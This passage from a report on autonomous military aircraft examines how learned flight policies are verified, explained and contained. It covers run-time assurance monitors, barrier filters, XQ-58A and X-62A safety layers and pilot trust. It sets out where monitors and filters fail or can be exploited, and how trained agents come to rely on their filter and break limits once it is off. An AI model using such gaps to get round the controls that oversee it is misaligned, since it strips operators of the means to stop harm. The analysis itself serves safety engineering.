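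In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. From the farthest starting point, the method guaranteed success in at least 69 per cent of runs. In normal conditions the vehicle succeeded every time, so the guarantee was correct but very conservative.

The result also depends heavily on tile size. Halving the width of the tiles from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent. (The test with the 69 per cent guarantee also used 0.5-unit tiles, so the two tests probably differed in starting point or sensor noise.) A low guaranteed rate may therefore result from a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

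The second test used a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a camera that estimates its position. The researchers report a guarantee of 99.91 per cent, but that figure is for starting points where the car was already on the slope and moving at or near top speed.

Peper and colleagues also tested whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment. They collected data there and calculated how likely it was that the new error rates fell within the original ranges. This confidence was 65 to 78 per cent in unchanged environments and 0 per cent in all ten environments that had changed a lot. They left out smaller changes because they couldn't tell whether these fell outside the model. They report the median confidence across all tiles, so up to half could have a lower confidence, and an enemy could try to force the vehicle into those tiles. Their mathematical guarantee applies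 to a stricter version of the method.

Scaling this up to a fighter would be extremely difficult. The waypoint test divided each of its two variables into 24 parts, giving 576 tiles. One aircraft's position, velocity and attitude take nine variables, so the same division would give about 2.6 trillion tiles, each needing its own samples.

### Reading a policy from outside

A verifier can check only the properties that engineers think to specify. Explanation methods are meant to show what the policy is doing without such a specification. They are useful for safety if they let people predict what the policy will do in situations that weren't used to produce the explanation.

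A surrogate decision tree is a set of if-then rules trained to imitate the policy, such as "if the enemy is behind and within 2 km, brake". An engineer can read the rules and compare them with a requirement. But if the policy makes fifty decisions a second, a tree that matches 95 per cent of them still differs from the policy two or three times a second. The disagreements may also be concentrated in rare situations, where the engineer most needs the explanation. Developers can avoid this by using the tree instead of the network to fly the aircraft, so that the rules are the policy, though the tree may well fight worse.

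Saliency methods measure how strongly each input affects the output. In the hand-worked network, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the output is 0.5, and a small reduction in *a* lowers it by the same amount. Cutting *a* by 0.7 changes the output to 0.2, because the other ReLU switches on, whereas extrapolating from small changes would give −0.2. Extrapolating from a saliency map that highlights the enemy's wing can be wrong for the same reason, so the map doesn't show what the policy would do if the wing were hidden.

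### Policies with named orders

Developers can also build a policy from parts with understandable names. In the simulated air combat of Selmonaj and colleagues, a commander gives orders to attack a particular enemy or to escape, and a separate network carries out each type of order. The commander chooses again after ten time steps, about a second, or earlier if there is an important event such as the loss of an aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues say this hierarchy makes the system explainable, and a log of the orders is easier to read than thousands of weights.

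The names can be misleading, however. The "escape" network can still fire weapons and destroy enemies, although training never rewarded it for doing so. The name describes its designers' goal, and a pilot who took it to mean that the aircraft wouldn't shoot would be wrong. An order also leaves most of the behaviour open. At each step, an aircraft with rockets can choose among 13 changes of heading and 9 speeds, and can fire its cannon, its rockets, both or neither, which makes 468 combinations.

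Simpler orders may reduce performance. The commander's share of wins fell from 64 to 54 per cent when it could no longer choose a target and could order only "attack" or "escape".

Selmonaj and colleagues report how often the commander gave each kind of order, but not whether knowing the order helps anyone predict the next manoeuvre. Testers could check this by having pilots guess the next manoeuvre with and without seeing the orders. If seeing the orders doesn't improve the guesses, the orders only make the behaviour seem understandable.

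### Reading a policy from inside

One way interpretability researchers study the activity inside a policy's network is to train a small program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from it, such as whether the enemy is within firing range. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but the policy may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter that part of the activity and see whether the policy behaves as though the enemy had moved into or out of range.

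A probe needs examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. If every other aircraft in the recordings is an enemy, a probe can't learn to tell "get behind the enemy" from "get behind whatever is there" any better than the policy could.

The best evidence for an explanation comes from changing something and observing the result. Gleave and colleagues confirmed their explanation for the simulated runner's defeats by blinding the runner. The Dutch researchers had sensible explanations for the interceptor's swinging rudder, but their tests supported none of them.

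### Rules that nobody can write as formulas

Proofs need an exact property, and some rules for an armed aircraft are easy to state exactly. A minimum altitude of 1,000 feet and a minimum separation of 500 feet are

$$\mathbf G\,(h_t\ge 1{,}000)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf G\,(\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert\ge 500)$$

where *h*ₜ is the altitude in feet and *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the positions of the two aircraft.

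Other rules look exact but use terms that no formula defines. Peper and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian. The five seconds are easy to check, but the proof depends on a vision system to decide who counts as a pedestrian. Civilians would be much harder for an armed vehicle to identify, because a civilian and a fighter can look the same.

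The law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An engineer could write this as

$$\text{harm}\le k\times\text{advantage}$$

but nobody has an agreed way to measure the advantage of destroying a bridge, which may depend on where the army plans to be next week. Nor is there an agreed value of *k*. If engineers chose one, a verifier could prove at best that the policy respects their number, and a court or commander could still find the attack unlawful.

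Tactical sense is just as hard to express as a formula. An aircraft that climbs away and avoids every fight satisfies the formulas for altitude and separation but is useless as an escort.

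## Can fixed safety limits contain a policy that nobody fully understands?

Fixed limits can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude or inside a permitted area even if nobody understands the policy flying it. They work when engineers can measure the danger and the vehicle has a reliable way to escape it. They can't establish that a target is the right one or that a tactic is wise.

The usual way to enforce such limits is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, separately checked mechanism monitors the policy in operation and overrides it when the vehicle is about to break a limit. F-16s already carry such a mechanism to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic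 Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue didn't depend on the reason for the dive, so a similar system could protect a jet from a neural network's mistakes.

### One decision, step by step

A typical mechanism repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as pushing the nose down.
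2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft, and whether a backup controller could still recover it from there.
3. A decision rule accepts the command if recovery would still be possible, and otherwise replaces it.
4. After a rejection, the backup controller flies a simple recovery, such as rolling level and pulling up.

Suppose the limit is a floor of 10,000 feet and the aircraft is diving at 400 feet per second. The backup can reduce the rate of descent by 64 feet per second every second, which is about 2 g. To level out, it needs

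$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{400^2}{2\times 64}=1{,}250\ \text{ft}$$

The monitor therefore has to act by 11,250 feet, or by 11,450 if the backup takes half a second to respond. At 11,000 feet the aircraft is still above the floor but can no longer avoid dropping below it. This is why Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that are within a limit now from the smaller set from which the vehicle can stay within it.

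The main attraction is that engineers can check the monitor and the backup without checking the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this check doesn't get harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining, as they do tests of the policy itself.

But the check depends on how accurately it models the vehicle. If the monitor assumes a 2 g pull-up and a heavily loaded aircraft can manage only 1 g, the aircraft needs 2,500 feet to level out and the monitor acts 1,250 feet too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance doesn't replace having some confidence in the policy.

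### Four ways to intervene

Engineers can also use cruder mechanisms than this one, or gentler ones:

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limiter | A command is above or below a fixed value | Cuts the command back to that value | Takes no account of what several commands do together |
| Envelope trip | Speed, altitude or another measurement passes a limit | Disconnects the policy | Acts too late unless the limit leaves room to recover |
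| Switch to a backup | The backup would soon be unable to recover the vehicle | Gives the backup full control | Intervenes abruptly |
| Minimal correction | A command would use up the safety margin too fast | Changes the command as little as possible | Needs more computing and a good model of how commands affect the margin |

With the switching method, engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If it gets control back as soon as the danger has passed, it may head straight for the limit again, and control can flip rapidly between the policy and the safety system. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

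### The barrier condition

Minimal correction usually relies on a barrier condition, under which the safety margin may shrink no faster than a constant times the margin. If *h* is the margin and α the constant, the condition is

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where the dot means the rate of change. With a floor of 10,000 feet, *h* is the altitude minus 10,000. If α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second at 12,000 feet, 50 at 10,500 and zero at the floor. The cap falls along with the altitude, so an aircraft that obeys it never goes through the floor. When the policy asks for a steeper descent, the filter picks the closest command that meets the condition.

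This is smoother than switching, but it restricts the policy earlier. The 2 g backup from the earlier example could still save an aircraft descending at about 250 feet per second at 10,500 feet, five times the barrier's cap. Engineers can raise the constant α to allow steeper dives, but if they set it too high, the aircraft can't slow its descent fast enough to stay under the cap. With α at 0.5, the cap at 12,000 feet is 1,000 feet per second, and an aircraft descending at that speed would need an impossible 15 g or so to stay within the cap as it lost altitude.

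Real aircraft need a stricter form of the condition. The simple one treats the rate of descent as something the filter can set instantly, whereas the controls act on acceleration. An aircraft that reaches the cap while its descent is still speeding up will overshoot it. Engineers can deal with this by applying the same rule twice, so that the gap between the actual descent and the cap may not close too fast either. With 0.1 for both constants, this gives

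$$\ddot h\ge-0.2\,\dot h-0.01\,h$$

where two dots mean vertical acceleration. At 12,000 feet, an aircraft descending at 100 feet per second may hold that rate. At 150 it must already be slowing its descent by 10 feet per second every second, even though it is well within the original cap of 200. The guarantee also requires that the aircraft can always produce the acceleration the formula asks for.

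*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a barrier filter called Guardrails on a fighter, the X-62A, between 9 and 20 September 2024. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. That is the right way to test a filter, but 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent even if the test points were a random sample, which they weren't. The tests also had a person flying the jet, and a learned policy might produce commands that no test pilot would think of.

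### The XQ-58A hazard analysis

One public account of safety limits around a learned policy concerns the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) reports that agents trained by machine learning flew it for three hours on 25 July 2023, in formation with an F-15E. This was the first flight of the laboratory's own learned agents on the aircraft.

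Before the flight, the squadron responsible for the test examined what could go wrong. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a presentation from that squadron and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe the analysis. The agents had learned by trial and error in simulation, and they controlled the jet's roll rate, throttle and g-force. A separate programme had developed the aircraft, so the two had not been designed to fit together. The team put three layers of protection around the agents:

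- The aircraft's own flight computer clipped commands to a minimum and maximum, and disabled the agent if the jet passed a limit on speed or altitude.
- On the autonomy side, developers had trained the agents to stay within the limits, and an agent was meant to disable itself if it exceeded them.
- On the ground, the remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had instructions to do so if the jet exceeded any limit. The team also briefed everybody on unsafe things the agent might do.

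In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and which information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask how it could cause harm if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too short or long. Then they look for what might cause each of these problems.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate this with an uncrewed aircraft landing with little fuel. Its software has no measurement of the wind at the runway, so it estimates the crosswind from how much the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and it abandons the landing because that estimate is too high. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and expects the aircraft to land, so he doesn't force the landing in time. The accident happens without any component breaking, because the software and the operator act on different information. A test of either one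 alone could easily miss this.

For the XQ-58A, the team held three sessions totaling 11 days, including training. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protection could handle it. This is a sensible way to deal with a policy nobody fully understands, and the conclusions still hold after developers retrain the agent. The analysis found three main problems.

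The command limiters checked the size of each command but not combinations or sequences of commands. An agent could cut the throttle while pulling hard, with both commands inside their limits, and lose speed dangerously fast. It could also roll right, then left, then right again, a little harder each time. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as excessive commands.

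An automatic cut-off that hasn't been tested in flight could fail the first time it is needed. The jet's cut-off had altitude and speed limits that testers couldn't easily change, so they could only test it by flying to the real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set a temporary floor several thousand feet higher and let the jet descend through it.

The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but that didn't always mean the agent was in control. A pilot who misjudges this may wait for the agent to correct a dive when it isn't flying, or be slow to disable it when it is.

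Bowers and Thomas judged the protection "effective but imperfect", since the aircraft's own mechanisms wouldn't prevent every likely problem. The team could cover the gaps with extra test procedures, but these tend to be heavy-handed. Some fixes were also makeshift because the design was already final, and Bowers and Thomas recommend doing this kind of analysis during design.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer behind the rogue-drone thought experiment, was more optimistic. In a statement quoted in The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat Challenge Problem While Under AI Control*, he said the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". One successful flight can show that the layers don't interfere with each other. Unless the agent did something dangerous during the flight, the test shows much less about whether the layers would stop a dangerous agent.

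The location also made recovery easier. When the cut-off acted, an automatic manoeuvre was to level the wings and nose, hold the speed and give control to the remote pilot. The flight took place over offshore ranges in the Gulf of Mexico, where flying straight and level is safe, though it could be fatal in a mountain valley.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A has a much older and more thorough system. According to The Air Current, it monitors over 200 limits, and engineers first proved it in the late 1990s. When the jet approaches a limit, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said things still seem to be going badly for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

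The school left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the jet to run learned agents. According to Edwards Air Force Base's announcement about the dogfighting project, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Few teams could have checked such changes to an aviation standard at that pace, but these teams didn't need to, because a flaw in the agent's tactics couldn't easily take the jet past a limit. Gray told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The rating reflects the protection around the agents, so an agent with very poor tactics might have received it too.

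The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves, but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out automatic disengagements, which the announcement doesn't mention. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting, which is hardly enough time for a person to notice and correct a mistake. Safety in such moments depends on automatic limits or on the agent itself.

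### Does a policy come to depend on its filter?

Developers can add a safety filter after training or train the policy with the filter already running. Training with the filter exposes the policy to the conditions in which it will fly. But the filter blocks dangerous commands before they have consequences, so the policy may not learn to stop issuing them.

To find out, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, all in simulation. The researchers then tested the agents with the filter on and off. These are the results for one training algorithm, with a filter that switches to a backup:

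| Task | Penalty in training for triggering the filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Researchers found that agents "sometimes" come to rely on the safety filter, depending partly on the random numbers used in training. Penalizing agents for triggering the filter makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, as the two-dimensional docking task shows.

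Success rates can also hide a policy's dependence on its filter. In tests of another type of filter, which has a safe region worked out in advance, agents trained without the penalty docked successfully 85 per cent of the time with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off. Despite the similar success rates, with the filter off they broke a speed limit about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke one about once in 700 steps. Anyone checking whether a combat policy relies on its filter should therefore count violations as well as successes.

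*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a policy's dependence on its filter isn't a problem if the filter stays on in use. This is true as long as the filter works. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98 per cent for Auto GCAS. Suppose that means it prevents 98 out of 100 crashes that would otherwise happen. A pilot who needs it once in 1,000 flights would then crash about once in 50,000 flights, while a policy that needs it once per flight would crash about once in 50. How often a policy triggers its filter is therefore an important safety figure.

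Adding the filter only after training has drawbacks too. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained some policies with a filter and others with penalties or constraints instead, then tested the second group with and without the same filter.

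In the symmetric version of the game, adding the filter raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, three of the four types of policy won less often with the filter. The win rate of the most successful of the three fell from 68 to 46 per cent, and it became no safer. The policies trained with the filter won 77 per cent of games in one version of the game and 78 per cent in the other. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

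*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with the filter need not lower the performance a policy can finally reach. Wu and colleagues extend this result to contests between two players, but they assume a perfect filter and an opponent who also sticks to safe manoeuvres, whereas an enemy may be willing to ram. In simulation their policies held up well against reckless opponents, but the filter was a neural network, and the robots still broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of symmetric games.

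Newer work on simple machines suggests the same. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the filter worsened the control of a simulated pendulum, cart and drone. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested a learned controller and its filter on real drones that imitated spacecraft. None of these studies involved a vehicle in combat.

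For an armed vehicle, the best approach is probably to train the policy with the same safety filter it will have when deployed, penalise it for triggering the filter, and test it with the filter on and off. Tests with the filter off should take place in simulation, where unsafe actions can't hurt anyone.

### What a limit can't judge

A barrier needs a margin that software can calculate from measurements, such as altitude above a floor or distance from the edge of a permitted area. No such measurement shows whether the people in a truck are soldiers. Engineers can have a neural network estimate the probability that they are, and block any shot when the estimate is too low, but then the limit is only as reliable as the network and is no longer a simple, separately checked mechanism.

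Limits can still reduce the damage from a wrong decision. If software blocks weapon release outside a box 10 km across and the aircraft carries two missiles, a faulty policy can attack at most two wrong targets, both inside the box. That may be enough reassurance if the box covers an empty stretch of sea, but not if it contains a town.

Safety limits also can't ensure that a tactic is sound. An aircraft can stay above its minimum altitude, inside its area and below its maximum speed while flying straight towards an air-defence battery. A limit can also cause a loss. If an aircraft can only dodge a missile by diving to 9,000 feet, a filter that holds it at 10,000 feet to keep it clear of the ground will get it shot down. Auto GCAS has a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and pilots can turn the system off. For an uncrewed aircraft, somebody would have to decide when to reduce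 the buffers or turn the system off, possibly in advance.

Limits can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. A single system that handles both limits together could find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, though it costs more to develop. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines avoiding other aircraft with staying inside an area, but so far only in simulation.

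An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. In the AlphaDogfight final, the human pilot took the fifth fight down towards the minimum altitude. An enemy pursued by an aircraft with the barrier described above could drop to 10,200 feet, where the barrier limits the pursuer's descent to 20 feet per second. He could also try to trigger the backup controller, which always rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, making its movements easy to predict for the next few seconds.

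### With no safety pilot and no link

On both test aircraft, a person took over at the end of a recovery. The XQ-58A flight also needed a remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software, a test conductor and a chase pilot who could report weather and nearby aircraft by radio. An air force with hundreds of uncrewed fighters can't provide a team like that for each one, and an enemy can jam the link to any of them.

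Without a person, the backup controller has to do more than steady the aircraft. A ground vehicle can often stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, which Hobbs and colleagues give as an example of a safe recovery state, but only until it runs out of fuel, and circling near the enemy makes it an easy target. It could fly home on a planned route if its navigation still works. The backup controller could also return control to the policy, although whatever made the policy approach the limit may still be there.

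Sensor faults are a harder problem. Auto GCAS is designed to do no harm first, avoid interfering second, and prevent collisions third. If a subsystem it relies on fails, it doesn't intervene, because a false altitude could make it fly the jet into the ground. This is a good rule when a pilot is on board, but on an uncrewed aircraft with no link to an operator, it would leave the policy unprotected just when its sensor data may be wrong. Designers therefore need a backup that can fly on the remaining sensors.

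The link may also fail for the same reason it is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy needs human intervention on one flight in 100 and the link fails on one flight in 100. If the two events are independent, they coincide on one flight in 10,000. But if enemy jamming both cuts the link and creates an unfamiliar situation that the policy handles badly, they could coincide on as many as one flight in 100.

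## Do operators trust these vehicles to the right degree?

It is too early to tell. Researchers have measured how much pilots trust automated aircraft, but they have rarely compared that trust with how often the aircraft was right. Few of the public experiments put a learned policy in control of a real fight. Experience with older weapons shows that people can rely on automation too much, and that an armed force can go from using a system too freely to barely using it. Fixed safety limits can't be used to judge targets or tactics, so if a vehicle has a human supervisor, the supervisor has to judge them.

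### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, how well it does the job in the situation at hand. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, explains why trust and reliance can differ. For example, a pilot may trust the software completely and still fly by hand because he has no time to engage it. Later studies of pilots still use the review's definition of trust.

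Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

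A pilot's trust can match an autonomous wingman's average reliability and still be wrong when conditions change. Suppose the wingman's reliability drops from 95 to 60 per cent in haze. If the pilot's trust barely changes, it has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to the task, so that a pilot can trust the wingman to hold formation without trusting it to choose targets.

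Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: what the machine has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Nobody can read a learned policy's tactics from its weights, so pilots have to rely mostly on its past performance. According to research that Lee and See review, trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile.

For a pilot who can take over at any time, Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives a more practical test, which he draws from work by Okamura and Yamada. Let *P*_auto be the software's true chance of success, *P*_man the pilot's own chance, and *P*_trust the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. The two failures are then

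$$\text{over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}}>P_{\text{man}}>P_{\text{auto}}\qquad\text{under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}}<P_{\text{man}}<P_{\text{auto}}$$

If a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights himself and believes the software would win 70 per cent when it would win only 50, he leaves it engaged and lowers his chance of winning by ten percentage points. If he believes it would win 95 per cent when it would win 80, he overestimates it but is still right to leave it engaged. That overestimate becomes dangerous when conditions change and the software's true chance of winning falls below his own.

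### When a supervisor adds errors

A human supervisor can make a good system worse. Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 decisions and 900 are correct. Its operator overrides 30 per cent of the wrong decisions but also 5 per cent of the correct ones, and every override reverses the outcome. The operator fixes 30 errors and introduces 45, so the error rate rises from 10 to 11.5 per cent.

With *e* for the vehicle's error rate, *c* for the share of errors the operator catches and *f* for the share of correct decisions he overrides, the total is

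$$E=e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

The same operator has very different effects on different vehicles:

| Vehicle's correct decisions | Error without the operator | Error with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.65% |

To break even when the vehicle is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator would have to catch 45 per cent of its errors or reduce false overrides to about 3.3 per cent. As vehicles improve, operators therefore have to be more selective about overriding them, even though they see fewer errors to learn from.

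The total gives all errors equal weight, but they often aren't equally harmful. Suppose all the vehicle's errors are attacks on wrong targets, each ten times as harmful as letting a real target escape. If an escape counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm per decision is 0.10 × 10, or 1, without the operator. With him it is 0.07 × 10 + 0.045 × 1, or 0.745, so he reduces the average harm even though the number of errors rises.

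Well-calibrated trust improves the result further. Suppose the 90 per cent is an average of 95 per cent in familiar situations, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 45 per cent in unfamiliar ones. An operator who takes over only in unfamiliar situations, and is right in 70 per cent of them, reduces total error from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The operator must be able to recognise which situations are unfamiliar.

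### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 a little over a week later, killing the pilot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024) counts three in 12 because it includes an F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

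Engineers programmed Patriot's behaviour, and none of its tactics were learned. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the rules for this mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a target.

The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and Patriot's software misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) listed among the causes the wide criteria that engineers had programmed into the system for identifying such missiles. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed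 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Hawley argues that the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system without question. After using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army cut the crews' experience and training, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about the risks of such automation in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

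A human check can also fail if people misunderstand the state of the machine. After the Tornado was lost, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor found the F/A-18. (The XQ-58A's remote pilot faced a similar risk, with no direct signal that the learned agent was in control.)

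The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. It may have been a sensible precaution, but it also gave up the system's main advantage, its speed.

Analysts disagree about how much of this was the operators' fault. *Machine Failing* attributes the accidents mainly to a development process that gathered user feedback too late to change the design. Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had already shown up in training exercises. The Army's own research team also warned against blaming the crews too much, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. But poor development and excessive trust could both have contributed. Crews can hardly trust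 a system to the right degree if the people who know about a weakness neither fix it nor train them to watch for it. This would be harder still with a learned policy, because nobody may know about the weakness until the policy fails.

### Pilots who let software fly the dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) studied whether a pilot would let software fly a dogfight while he managed the wider battle. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) outlines one way to measure the pilot's trust. Researchers give him a second task and track his eyes to see how he divides his attention. The more he watches the fight, the less he presumably trusts the software. But he may also look away because the second task is difficult, so eye movements have to be combined with other measures.

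SoarTech, where Taylor works, led the first phase of the trust research. It modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Test pilots also flew in two-seat L-29 jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. In January 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School hosted a "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and it planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the design of these tests but gives no results.

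*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports results from a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, that measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust during live combat manoeuvres. The pilots worked on other combat tasks, with and without a system meant to help them divide their attention. With the system, trust and task performance rose and workload fell.

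Better performance with less work is a good result, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. The agents' control of the aircraft was also only simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether pilots would notice a real policy making a mistake.

### Trust on ordinary flights

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied two test pilots and three engineers who had tested an autonomous light aircraft for about 200 hours between 2021 and 2023. They later watched recordings, looked at flight data, and rated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they had needed to let it continue. The pilot would intervene when the trust needed exceeded the actual trust.

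The required level of trust was very low while taxiing and highest during landing. During takeoff, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch to disengage the software. In cruise, the software held its path more precisely than the pilot did, and trust rose slowly. But pilots accepted larger test oscillations when they flew the aircraft themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

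These findings are plausible, but they rely on five people reconstructing their trust from memory and recordings. They based their ratings partly on when the pilot had disengaged the software, so the ratings can't independently show that low trust caused the disengagements. Most of the researchers work for the aircraft's developer, Ribbit, and the analysis covers normal flights without combat.

Javorsek suggests measuring combat autonomy in hours per disengagement, much as developers of self-driving cars report miles per disengagement. But a pilot sometimes took over while taxiing because the software drove too gently, which had nothing to do with safety. Such impatience can lower the score, and a pilot who trusts the system too much can raise it by letting its mistakes pass.

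### Directing uncrewed wingmen

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment, from the training and simulation company CAE. Each of 28 participants directed four simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft from an F-16 simulator. Half were military pilots, averaging around 1,600 flight hours, and half had little or no flying experience. In each of four missions, they had to decide whether five radar signals came from real air defences or decoys. A tablet combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack.

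Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Average trust was 3.82 in missions with good or initially good advice and 2.37 in those with bad or initially bad advice. It is encouraging that people adjusted their trust to the system's accuracy, but reports told them soon after each decision whether it had been right. A pilot in combat may never find out whether a destroyed target was a real launcher.

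Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy anchors trust and that later changes in accuracy make little difference. But by their account, the mission that began badly had three bad recommendations and two good ones, and the one that began well had the reverse, so participants may have responded to the majority rather than the order. A table in the paper also gives a different schedule for two of the missions, which would contradict the conclusion. The conclusion needs a test that separates the order of the recommendations from the number of good ones, because an operator who sticks to a first impression would be slow to notice an enemy's new trick.

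The wingmen in this experiment followed programmed behaviour and gave advice about targets, so it didn't test trust in learned tactics either.

### Why asking pilots isn't enough

How much people say they trust automation may not predict how much they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a multitasking computer task. Automation was available for four subtasks and was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither the aviators' general attitude to technology nor their stated trust in this automation predicted how much they used it.

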